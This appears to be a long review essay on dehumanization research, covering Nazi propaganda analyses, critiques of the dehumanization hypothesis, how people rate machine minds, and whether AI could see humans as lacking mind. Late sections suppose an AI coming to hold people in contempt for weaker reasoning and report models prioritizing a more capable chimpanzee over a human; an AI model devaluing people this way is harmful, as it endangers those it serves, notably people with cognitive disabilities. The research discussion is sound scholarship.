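percentage of mental-state words = b₀ + b₁ × (months since November 1927) + b₂ × (1 if the killing has begun, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since the killing began)

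Here b₁ is the monthly trend before July 1941, b₂ is the sudden change at that point, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. For comparison, they fitted the same equation to passages from the same propaganda that were not about Jews.

| | Agency, about Jews | Experience, about Jews | Agency, other passages | Experience, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend before (b₁) | −0.002 (n.s.) | −0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
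| Sudden change (b₂) | 0.47 | 0.32 (n.s.) | 0.45 | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Change in trend (b₃) | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.009 (n.s.) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

("n.s." means not statistically significant.)

Words for feeling became rarer in the passages about Jews before the killing began, by a little over half a percentage point in total. They became more common in the other passages, so the decline was not a general change in the propaganda's style. Words for negative emotions showed no trend in the passages about Jews, which counts against the idea that the propagandists were only becoming more hostile.

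After July 1941, agency words became more common in the passages about Jews, especially words for intention, such as "plans", and for malice, such as "evil". The word "guilty" also appeared more often. Landry, Orr and Mere interpret this as demonization, in which propagandists portrayed Jews as capable schemers with a subhuman moral character. But the sudden increase was almost as large in passages that were not about Jews (0.45) as in those that were (0.47), so much of it may reflect a change in wartime propaganda generally. Afterwards, agency words kept increasing in the passages about Jews, though the change in trend was not quite significant (p = 0.064), while they declined in the other passages.

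The researchers call their results suggestive. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse. Before July 1941, 81 percent of months had too little, compared with 44 percent afterwards. One person selected the passages, and several of the effects were small. Counting words also ignores what a sentence means, so a claim that Jews feel no pity could count as a reference to feeling.

The decline in words for feeling began before the mass shootings, so it cannot have started as an excuse for them. It could have excused earlier persecution, since the Nazis had taken away Jews' legal rights and attacked them in the streets long before 1941. The timing is consistent with dehumanization helping to cause the killing, but also with a regime that was already becoming more violent changing its propaganda and policy together.

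The later emphasis on scheming and guilt fits better with propaganda serving as an excuse. Landry, Orr and Mere suggest that propagandists may have been offering a justification to executioners distressed by shooting civilians. The emphasis also fits the theory that people who think they are punishing someone want a guilty victim. But propaganda is evidence of what the regime wanted people to believe, which may not be what the killers thought. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats did less to fuel Nazi officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy, which would have made it easier for people to do nothing.

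### Why accuse a rat of treason?

According to Traldi, the philosopher Kate Manne argued in 2016 that theories of dehumanization overstate how much seeing others as human disposes us to treat them decently. One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. Rodger said he was punishing women for ignoring him and throwing themselves at other men. He was enraged because he believed women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him.

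Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, applies the argument to propaganda. In a 1939 text, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. A rat cannot be a criminal or a traitor, so a writer who makes such accusations must at least implicitly regard the accused as human. Over adds, following Manne, that repeatedly reminding a rat that it is a rat would be pointless. Calling a person a rat is an insult because both sides know it is false.

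Humiliation and punishment raise the same problem. Guards who force a prisoner to crawl rely on his pride, and a show trial makes sense only if the accused could have acted differently. Over concludes that distinctly human qualities can put people in danger. A group that seems cunning or spiteful may be at greater risk than one that seems incapable of either.

The argument shows that many cruel people recognize minds in their victims, which is a serious problem for any theory that defines dehumanization as failing to notice a mind. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a torturer knows his prisoner suffers and still thinks of him as a lower kind of being. The point about rats is also too broad, because if calling people vermin is evidence that the speaker considers them human, it is hard to imagine any insult that would show the opposite. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary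 on Over (2020)*, complain that this makes Over's own position almost impossible to refute.

### Human and subhuman at once

David Livingstone Smith agrees that dehumanizers see their victims as human, but he argues in *On Inhumanity* that they also see them as subhuman, because people can hold contradictory beliefs. To their dehumanizers, victims look human but seem to have a subhuman essence, which Smith thinks makes them uncanny and frightening. On this view, a propagandist who calls the same people vermin and traitors would be expressing both beliefs.

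Traldi replies that people can believe contradictions, but that this contradiction doesn't fit the rest of Smith's theory. Smith holds that recognizing someone as human automatically inhibits us from killing him, and that dehumanization explains how killers overcome the inhibition. If they never stop seeing the victim as human, the inhibition should remain. Smith has a possible reply, since he also writes that the inhibition may only be dampened. A belief in a subhuman essence could weaken it without removing it, but he would then have to explain when the weakening is enough for someone to kill.

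Landry, Ghezae and colleagues asked people whether they meant their ratings literally. In six of their seven samples, anyone who had placed a group at 70 or lower on the Ascent scale had to explain the rating. Of 1,180 such people, 59 percent said they believed the group was in some sense "truly less than human", and 41 percent said they were expressing another attitude. The literal answer was least common among Russians rating Ukrainians (42 percent) and most common among Ukrainians rating Russians (67 percent). On a seven-point scale, people who gave the literal answer supported violence 0.41 points more than others with the same levels of dehumanization and dislike.

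The words "in some sense" leave room for a moral judgment, and an angry person may not want to take back an insult. But if dehumanizing statements were always figures of speech, we would expect far fewer people to insist on them when offered an easy alternative.

Vaes and colleagues define dehumanization as a matter of degree, so they see no contradiction. In their view, someone can seem human enough to be guilty of treason and still seem less human than other people.

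Giner-Sorolla and colleagues develop this reply by comparing humanness with other everyday categories. People judge whether something belongs to a category partly by how closely it resembles a typical member, so a penguin counts as a bird but seems less typical than a robin. Similarly, people might see someone as falling short of the typical human in mental complexity, capacity to suffer or concern for others, but not in every respect. A criminal can seem intelligent and still remind people of a wild dog or the Terminator. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues add that no researcher claims dehumanization explains every act of cruelty, and that Bandura's theory includes several other ways people silence their consciences.

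They concede two of Over's points. Some cruelty exploits the victim's imagination and self-respect, so researchers cannot assume that people who attribute such capacities to others will treat them better. People also protect babies, and some protect embryos, although neither has a typical human mind. A humanlike mind may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary for moral concern. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues want researchers to use the word "dehumanization" only when denying a capacity makes people less willing to count someone as human. Otherwise, it would be simpler to say that people deny the capacity.

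### What would prove the theory wrong?

Treating dehumanization as a matter of degree makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Over (2020), in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, notes that the theory's defenders now say people sometimes dehumanize outgroups, sometimes their own group and sometimes even themselves, and that this only sometimes leads to harm. Over asks them to specify which results would prove the theory wrong.

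Over also argues that dehumanization is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. People attack others for human faults such as disloyalty, and they cherish pets they consider less than human. These examples refute the claims that dehumanization always leads to harm and that all harm depends on it. But smoking causes lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it. The more important question is whether dehumanization makes harm more likely when everything else is equal.

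For the historical evidence, Over suggests a preregistered count of animal comparisons and of words that apply only to humans, such as "traitor", in Nazi propaganda and in Rwandan radio broadcasts from before and during the 1994 genocide. A high proportion of animal comparisons would support the claim that victims seemed subhuman. If the comparisons mostly appeared beside other slurs, they might be one form of abuse among many. But Smith's revised theory also predicts this mixture, so researchers could not use the count to decide between his view and Over's.

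An experiment could better separate the causal explanations by varying how human someone seems while keeping him equally likeable. It would also have to let some participants harm him before rating him. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | If the target seems less human but equally likeable | If people harm him before rating him |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization causes harm (Kelman, Bandura, Smith) | More harm, both for gain and as punishment | No particular prediction |
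| Dehumanization excuses harm afterwards | No change | He seems less human |
| Both come from hostility or stereotypes (Over) | No change | No change, unless people also come to think worse of him |
| Dehumanization matters for gain but not for punishment (Rai and colleagues) | More harm for gain, no more punishment | He seems less human after harm for gain, but not after punishment |

Participants in such a study might be able to take some of another person's payment, either to keep it or to punish him for cheating. Someone would then actually lose money, whereas participants in the thumb experiment only said what they would do. The researchers would need close to a thousand people to compare the two motives. They would also have to measure both mind and humanness. Rai's and Landry's teams each measured only one of these, which may be why they reached different conclusions.

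The hardest part would be writing descriptions that make one man seem less human to participants than another, but no less pleasant or honest. This may be possible if, as Vaes and colleagues argue, people dehumanize some people they like. If researchers tried many descriptions and every one that made an adult seem less human also made him seem a worse person, this would support Over's view that judgments of humanness are largely judgments of character.

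## How do people judge the minds of machines?

Researchers have also asked people how well machines can plan and feel. The only machine in the 2007 survey was the robot Kismet. AI systems have since become far more capable, but people still tend to credit them with some ability to plan and act and very little ability to feel. Someone who dehumanizes other people mechanistically sees them in a similar way, as competent but cold. It is a mistake to think that a hospital patient feels nothing, but probably accurate to think so of a robot vacuum cleaner.

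### Ratings of robots, chatbots and self-driving cars

Ladak and colleagues made the widest comparison. Their 975 American participants each rated about half of 26 entities, of which 14 were AI systems and the others ranged from a rock to an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then rated from 0 to 100 how able it was to make plans and control itself (agency) and to feel pain and pleasure (experience). On the same scale, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how responsible it would be for a bad outcome (moral agency), and how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved (moral patiency).

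| | Lowest entity | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla self-driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

Cicero, a program that negotiates and bluffs in the board game Diplomacy, received an agency score that did not differ significantly from a toddler's. This may be because one of the two agency questions was about self-control. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as able to feel as a rock, and they rated even Jennie, a robot puppy, well below an ant. These low ratings matter because, among the AI systems, perceived ability to feel predicted moral patiency (being seen as deserving moral concern) more than twice as strongly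 as perceived agency did.

The scores for moral agency were higher, and the self-driving car's was close to a chimpanzee's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that people also blame AI systems when they have to divide up fault. They gave 199 American mock jurors cases such as a fake kidnapping in which criminals had cloned a voice, and 36 percent assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The AI's share went to the victim or the person who had used the AI, rather than to the company that had deployed it, in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. People can blame a machine without attributing a mind to it, as they do when they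 blame faulty brakes.

Even when the average rating is near the bottom of the scale, a minority may disagree. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks American adults whether any existing AI system is sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that one in five said yes in 2023, and one in ten thought ChatGPT was sentient. In late 2024, 17 percent of a nationally representative sample said that sentient AI existed, 45 percent said it did not, and 38 percent were unsure.

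The answers also depend on how researchers recruit participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared the 2024 national sample of 1,099 people with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In the Prolific sample, 11 percent thought that sentient AI existed and 64 percent thought it did not. Prolific participants also attributed less mind to AI, averaging 40.6 rather than 45.6 on an index that combines thinking and feeling. Far more of them had talked to an AI (64 percent compared with 29 percent), but differences in experience and demographics did not explain the gap in attitudes. Ladak's team recruited through Prolific, so the scores in that study may be somewhat too low for Americans in general.

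For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) asked people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to rate AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Participants then talked for 15 minutes with Jackie, a chatbot the researchers had created on the companion app Replika, and rated it 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. Although Jackie was designed for companionship, they rated its capacity to feel no higher than that of AI in general. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, Jackie's ratings would be about 49 and 22. Ladak's participants gave ChatGPT and other chatbots lower scores, but the questions and samples were too different to show that opinions have changed.

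### When denying feeling is accurate

A low score for experience means something different when the target is a machine. Researchers can assume that Belgians and North Africans are equally capable of remorse, but they have no comparable standard for judging answers about AI systems. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts agree sentient AI does not yet exist, although most believe it is possible. If those experts are right, a participant who gives ChatGPT zero for experience is correct, and the 17 percent who believe sentient AI already exists are mistaken.

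The word "dehumanization" fits machines badly, because a chatbot has no humanity for anyone to deny. People could still be unfair to a machine by denying it a capacity that it has. But the common judgment that machines have some agency and little experience is not evidence of unfairness, because an accurate observer might judge them the same way.

People can also see too much mind in a machine. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to chatbots that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 language model. They instructed the chatbots to show different levels of warmth and competence, or of two kinds of empathy. Participants rated the warmest version 1.3 points more humanlike than the coldest on a seven-point scale, and they also rated the more empathic versions as more humanlike. Competence made people trust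 the chatbot much more but had no significant effect on how humanlike it seemed.

Telling a language model to sound friendly is unlikely to give it feelings it lacked a moment earlier. Jennie ranked highest for experience in Ladak's ratings, which raises a similar doubt because its makers designed it to look and move like a puppy. People apparently respond to a machine's manner and appearance, which may be poor evidence of whether it feels anything. This can make their ratings inaccurate, but it is a different fault from prejudice.

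### A test for bias

Researchers can look for prejudice without first settling whether machines are conscious. They could show everyone the same machine doing the same things and vary only a detail that has no bearing on its mind, such as the group it supposedly belongs to, whether participants profit from using it, or whether it threatens their jobs. If participants' ratings of the machine's mind change with that detail, at least some of the ratings must be wrong, because whether a machine has feelings doesn't depend on who profits from it.

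This test reveals a bias but not which of the ratings is closer to the truth. It also cannot detect an error that everyone shares, so if chatbots did suffer and nobody believed it, people would still pass. The test works only if the detail is irrelevant. For example, participants who think one country has better engineers than another might reasonably expect its robots to be more intelligent.

*Group membership.* The closest match to this design is a 2012 experiment by Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt. Participants rated a humanoid robot that supposedly belonged to their own national group or to a national outgroup. They attributed more mind and warmth to the ingroup robot, felt closer to it and preferred its design. The result resembles infrahumanization, but it is open to Over and Enock's objection to that research. Because participants preferred the ingroup robot's design too,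 their ratings of its mind may reflect a general liking for it.

People can also assign a robot to a social group because of how it looks. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) examined comments on YouTube videos of three humanlike robots, Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang. Commenters dehumanized the robots made to look Black or Asian more than the one made to look White. This is worrying evidence about racism, since the abuse presumably reflects attitudes toward people. It is weaker evidence about how people judge machine minds, because the robots differed in more than apparent race and appeared in different videos.

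People can also treat machines in general as an outgroup. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues mention "clanker", a slur for robots and AI systems that spread widely online. The word has the form of an ethnic insult, but calling a robot a noisy piece of metal does not deny it anything it obviously has. Some people who use the word may be angry at AI companies, and others may be joking. Researchers could test whether the word affects judgments of machine minds by having people read the same description of a chatbot, which calls it either a "clanker" or a "robot", and then rate what it can feel.

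People who had just eaten beef attributed less mind to cows, and people who imagined hurting a stranger for money attributed less mind to the stranger. Researchers could test for a similar effect with machines by paying people to overwork or delete a chatbot, then asking how much they think it can feel. The existing evidence on machines is less direct. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more emotion, but no more thought, to social robots than to robots with an economic function. People may find it convenient to believe that machines they want to use for profit feel less. They may also be making a sensible guess, since the makers of a social robot have more reason to give it something like emotions.

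One finding is that people attribute more mind to a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. Kind treatment is poor evidence that a robot can feel, so people's judgment looks like an unreliable test in this case, biased towards seeing a mind in the machine.

In four experiments with 2,702 participants in total, researchers described an AI system as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both, or neither. Describing the AI as sentient increased the mind people saw in it and their moral consideration for AI in general more than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did, and the effects of sentience on threat were inconsistent. Neither description reliably changed people's views on regulating AI.

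These results fit the 2007 survey, in which people tended to see beings that could feel as deserving protection. They also suggest that people have no fixed objection to the idea of a feeling machine, because their judgments changed with the description. But the experiments do not test for bias, because the researchers varied the evidence about the AI's mind and measured threat as an outcome. To learn whether threat makes people deny minds, they would need to give everyone the same description and tell only some of them that the system was about to take their jobs.

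After learning about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human, a finding known as the "AI effect." They may be reacting defensively, by redefining what is human to exclude machines. They may also have learned that calculation and memory are less special than they had thought.

### How humanlike AI can make people seem less human

Judgments of machines can also affect how people see one another. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports that makers of humanlike AI often associated robots with behaviours that autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text. The paper treats this as explicit dehumanization. That label seems too strong if the makers meant only that robots also communicate by text, but the comparison could still encourage the belief that autistic people are mechanical.

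Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose a broader effect that does not depend on whether the person being judged resembles a robot or belongs to a particular group. Their argument starts from assimilation, in which thinking about one example shifts a person's judgment of the whole category towards it. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill reason that a machine with apparent social and emotional skills seems similar enough to humans to affect how people see humans in general. Since the machine still seems to have less mind than a person, they argue, it leads people to attribute less mind to one another.

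They tested this in five preregistered experiments, all with participants from Prolific. The table compares participants who saw or read about a more emotional AI with those who saw or read about a less emotional one. Higher dehumanization scores mean participants saw people as less human.

| Study | Participants | Measure | More emotional AI | Less emotional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Support for poor working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
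| 2, ordinary robot | 451 in both parts | Dehumanization (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| 2, robot with superhuman vision | | Dehumanization (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 651 | Mechanistic dehumanization (1–7) | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| 3 | | Animalistic dehumanization (1–7) | 3.10 | 2.94 (not significant) |
| 4 | 280 | Humanness of a stranger (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| 4 | | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| 5 | 331 | Humanness of a customer service worker (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
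| 5 | | Donated a bonus to help workers | 37% | 50% |

#### Study 1: a dancing robot

Participants watched Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dance to music or do parkour, running and jumping over obstacles. Everyone read that it was a search-and-rescue robot. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it, including more feeling, although its average score for feeling was still only 1.76 out of 7.

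They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and making them wear tracking wristbands, although the difference for the wristbands alone was not significant. The two groups had equally positive attitudes towards humans in general, so the dancing robot had not simply made people more misanthropic. But the experiment did not measure how human the workers seemed, so it cannot show that dehumanization was responsible.

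#### Study 2: the effect reverses

Participants in the next experiment watched the same videos, then answered questions about people in general from Brock Bastian and colleagues' questionnaire, which includes comparisons with animals and robots. The dancing robot again increased dehumanization, on both the mechanistic and the animalistic items.

Half the participants also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal images. Among them the effect reversed, and those who had watched it dance dehumanized people less than those who had watched it do parkour. Kim and McGill attribute this to contrast, arguing that a robot with such abilities is too different to count as an example of anything human, so people become more aware of what separates humans from it. The reversal is evidence against the alternative explanation that impressive machines make humans look incompetent,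 because then the more powerful robot should have lowered people's opinion of humans further.

#### Study 3: feeling or intelligence?

Participants read about one of three AI services: a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a program that diagnoses illness from scans and other records, or a program that only summarizes survey answers. The therapy program increased mechanistic dehumanization compared with the other two. The diagnosis program seemed more capable of thinking and planning than the survey program, but did not significantly change how people saw other humans.

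Kim and McGill conclude that perceived feeling, rather than intelligence, produces the effect, and that people who see more experience in a machine then see less of it in humans. However, the therapy program also held conversations by text or voice, and the description of the diagnosis program mentioned no such ability, so conversation could have made the difference. The claim that only the mechanistic form changed is also uncertain, because animalistic dehumanization moved in the same direction and fell just short of significance (p = 0.067), and both forms had changed in the second study.

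#### Studies 4 and 5: gift cards and donations

The last two experiments measured choices with real consequences. In Study 4, participants read an article that ended by describing AI as either highly skilled at understanding and even "feeling" emotions, or still poor at it. They then rated an AI and a random stranger on a scale from an object with no intelligence to a fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human. Those who had read about emotionally skilled AI rated the AI higher and the stranger lower than the other group did. Participants then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose whether they would receive a gift card for Amazon or for the retailer Costco if they won a draw. More of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI chose Amazon.

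In Study 5, participants read about a virtual assistant for customer service. Some read that it adapts its tone to customers' emotional needs, and others read that it summarizes a customer's details for the human who takes over the call. Those who read about the emotional assistant rated the human worker as slightly less human and were less likely to give their 25-cent bonus to a fund for the workers' mental health.

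Both choices have other possible explanations. An enthusiastic article about AI may make people feel warmer towards a technology company such as Amazon. An assistant that deals with customers' emotions might seem to take a burden off the staff, who would then need less support. Kim and McGill's mediation analyses do find a path from the AI's humanness, through the person's humanness, to the choice. But the coefficients for that path are only 0.04 and 0.03, compared with overall effects of 0.51 and 0.54, so most of the change in behaviour seems to have another cause.

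The slider also has a weakness, because its upper end describes a mentally and emotionally mature person. Someone could place a stranger at 78 because they think many adults are immature. The dehumanization items in the earlier studies also included unflattering descriptions, such as superficial or unsophisticated. The first study's finding on general attitudes makes dislike a less likely explanation, but does not rule out a lower opinion of people's character.

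Five experiments and three supplementary ones produced results in the same direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But the effects were mostly small, and the statistical evidence for several of the results on humanness and behaviour was only moderate. Participants also answered within minutes of seeing the AI, so the experiments cannot show whether people who use chatbots every day come to treat others worse. Kadambi and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike reported greater changes in how they related to people. This is consistent with a lasting influence, but the people most inclined to humanize a chatbot may already have differed from the others.

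Kim and McGill expect that the effect may not keep growing as machines become more humanlike. They avoided using robots with realistic skin and hair, which can make people feel their human identity is threatened. People who feel this threat might emphasize the humanity of others to set themselves apart from the machine, much as the AI effect suggests.

### Seeing people as language models

Language models could also give people a new theory of how humans think. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) uses its title as the name for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. Until recently only people could hold an open-ended conversation, so fluent speech was a good sign of a human mind. Capraro suggests that people may now reason in the opposite direction and conclude that if language models can speak like humans, humans may think like them. The conclusion doesn't follow,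 because two systems can produce similar sentences in very different ways.

The belief could spread by analogy, as people infer that humans and machines think alike because they speak alike. It could also spread through vocabulary. A student who misremembers a date might say she "hallucinated" it, and a critic might call a novelist's work a recombination of "training data". Earlier generations compared the mind to hydraulics, machinery and computers, and psychologists have had a word for treating humans as machine-like, "mechanomorphism", since 1948. Capraro thinks the newest comparison may matter more because people express their thoughts to one another mainly through language.

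Like language models, humans predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and next-word prediction partly matches how the brain responds to language. In Capraro's account, the bias lies in treating these partial similarities as a complete explanation of the human mind, and so ignoring the body, emotion, personal history and responsibility to others. The belief will be difficult to measure because a questionnaire would have to distinguish people who exaggerate the similarities from those who recognize only the ones supported by neuroscience.

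LLMorphism resembles mechanistic dehumanization, but Capraro distinguishes the two. A person can believe that everyone, including herself, produces sentences by prediction, without feeling hostile or thinking that anyone matters less. She can still rush to help a friend who is hurt. The belief would become dehumanizing if, for instance, it led her to doubt that there was any feeling behind her friends' words.

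Capraro describes several ways it might do harm. An employer who sees staff as producers of text may find them easier to replace. A doctor might listen to what patients say but miss how ill they look, which would be especially dangerous for patients who cannot describe their symptoms well. Courts and ordinary people might also stop asking about someone's reasons and intentions if they saw an action as just the output of earlier inputs.

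These are hypotheses, and Capraro states that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. The closest evidence comes from Kim and McGill's experiments, which suggest that a humanlike machine can lower people's view of humans. But Kim and McGill did not ask whether participants thought that humans work like language models, and they attribute the effect to apparent emotion, whereas Capraro emphasizes fluent language. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people talk to a fluent but unemotional chatbot, then asking them to explain how a friend decides what to say. Researchers could also test people who know different amounts about the technology. Heavy users might be more likely to compare humans to language models, while people who understand how the models work might be better at seeing where the comparison fails.

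## Could an artificial mind see humans as lacking mind or feeling?

A language model that screens job applicants might have any of three faults. It might rate applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from another, because it learned from the writing of people who do the same. It might prefer application letters written by an AI system. Or it might underestimate what applicants can think and feel, for example by assuming that a rejection won't upset them.

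Only the underestimate matches dehumanization. A model that repeats ethnic bias has copied one human group's view of another, and doesn't necessarily have a low opinion of humans in general. A model that prefers AI-written letters may be responding only to their style.

Researchers study language models by collecting ratings and choices, much as they do with people. A person's rating usually expresses what that person thinks, but a model's may reflect what people tend to write on the subject or the character a researcher asked it to play. Nobody knows whether a model's ratings express any opinion, so it is safest to treat these results as evidence of how models behave.

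### Contempt and indifference

People who dehumanize someone see that person as falling short of a standard they believe they meet themselves. An AI system isn't human, so it can't see people as less human than itself in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent would be to credit people with less mind than they have, which would be a mistake because humans can plan, suffer and hope.

Haslam's two forms of dehumanization suggest two attitudes an AI might take toward humans. It might have contempt for them as poor reasoners, much as people look down on those they liken to animals. Or it might be indifferent to feelings it does not share, and treat people like objects.

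AI systems already outperform people on many reasoning tasks. A system that noticed this could wrongly conclude that people matter less because they reason less well, and come to hold them in contempt. People often judge animals this way, and a model trained on human writing could learn to judge people the same way.

Some evidence suggests that language models give reasoning ability more weight than people do. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested seven models and a group of people on dilemmas about which of two individuals to prioritize. When a chimpanzee had higher cognitive capacity than a human, five of the models put the chimpanzee first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick chose the midpoint of the scale. When both individuals were humans or both were chimpanzees, people favoured the more capable one only weakly, but nearly all the models did so strongly.

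This is worrying for people with cognitive disabilities. It is weaker evidence that an AI would put itself above humans, because the dilemmas did not include an AI and the models still favoured humans over equally capable chimpanzees. The models also accepted the stated capacities of each individual, so their choices reflected how much weight they gave those capacities rather than an underestimate of them.

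### The argument from vulnerability

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues are more concerned about indifference. Crable explains their reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain. They can learn to work out what others feel and react in the expected way, but this hardly stops them from doing harm. AI systems feel nothing, so they lack even the sociopath's fear of consequences. Developers who train a chatbot to recognize sadness and offer sympathy are therefore giving it the sociopath's skill without the concern that normally accompanies that skill.

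Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building machines that monitor internal variables representing their own health and try to keep them in balance. Designers would make harmful actions upset that balance and good ones restore it.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Damasio, develop this into a theory of how a machine might come to care about others. They begin with an agent that its surroundings can damage and that can enter a state it will never recover from, the equivalent of death. To survive for long, the agent must keep its options open. They measure this as empowerment, the agent's capacity to influence the variety of situations it could be in later.

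Other agents can widen or narrow those options. Partners who share resources and information can achieve more than they could alone, so the agent benefits from keeping its partners alive and able to act. The agent also has imperfect control over its own body, which blurs the line between itself and its surroundings. It may therefore come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself, and protect the partner for the same reason it protects its own body.

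Christov-Moore and colleagues outline simulations that could explore this but do not report a test. One difficulty is that the agent's concern for its partners seems to depend on their usefulness. The researchers reply that agents who restrict others to gain an advantage often end up with fewer options themselves. This may be true among equals, but an AI that other machines could power and repair might gain little from keeping humans safe.

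Human history is also a problem for the theory. Even if a mind must be vulnerable to care about others, being vulnerable does not guarantee that it will. The men who carried out the massacre at My Lai had bodies, felt pain and could die, and they still killed people who were vulnerable in the same ways.

Another objection is ethical, because a machine with something to lose might be able to suffer. *Artificial consciousness* reports a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for this reason.

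### Is an unfeeling machine like a psychopath?

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares AI agents to psychopaths who are calculating rather than impulsive. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still pursue a goal rationally. But psychopaths are conscious people with an emotional deficiency, whereas AI lacks these emotions because, as far as anyone has shown, it does not feel anything.

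AI agents also pursue goals that people have assigned to them, which weakens the argument for expecting harm. A system that feels nothing for its users might still serve them well if its goal includes their welfare, just as a smoke alarm protects a family without caring about them. The danger would come from goals that leave out people's welfare.

In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) respond to a critic who wrote that AI will never know how it feels to be human. They argue that today's systems are the wrong basis for judging what artificial empathy could become. Damasio could agree, since he wants engineers to build a different kind of machine.

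*In praise of empathic AI* makes a more direct challenge by comparing AI with how people actually behave. People's empathy is genuine, but it tires them, and they tend to avoid it for strangers and outgroups. AI seems to express empathy reliably and impartially. If so, a member of a despised minority might get a kinder answer from a machine that feels nothing than from a person who is able to empathize but prefers not to. This comparison concerns what AI says, however, and *Why care resists coding*, a paper about medicine, warns that simulated feeling can look like empathy but lack its moral basis.

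### Reading minds without caring

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into recognizing what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and wanting to help. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI will become very good at recognizing emotions, but argues that current systems neither share them nor care about the person.

Language models can already be good at working out what someone else is thinking. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs. Some programs tried to predict the player's next move, so a good player had to anticipate that prediction and choose a different move. OpenAI's GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to suit each opponent and did better than the human players. In another game, in which an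 employee decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5's score did not differ significantly from people's.

These games reward a player for predicting an opponent in order to beat him, a skill that a con artist also needs. A high score is evidence that a model can represent other minds, but not that it would help them.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used simulations to separate observing a partner's internal state from being affected by it. Their agents were simple programs that learned to keep an internal state, comparable to hunger or energy, within a healthy range. Agents helped their partners only when the partner's state affected their own, which made the partner's distress a problem for them too.

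The result follows closely from the design. An agent whose only aim is to regulate itself has no reason to help a partner whose distress does not affect it, however clearly it can observe that distress. The simulations show that information about suffering does not produce help by itself. Shared distress may not be the only way to produce help, since the researchers could also have rewarded the agents for helping.

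### Models that repeat bias between human groups

People credit their own group with deeper feelings, and language models can reproduce this. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, used 6,050 short accounts of events that had made people feel one of twelve emotions, such as sadness after a series of job rejections. They told a model to take on an identity, such as a white person, and told it that the person in the account was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. The model then predicted how strongly that person felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. Other versions used nationalities and religions.

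The table shows how much higher the predictions were when the model's assigned identity matched the other person's group.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
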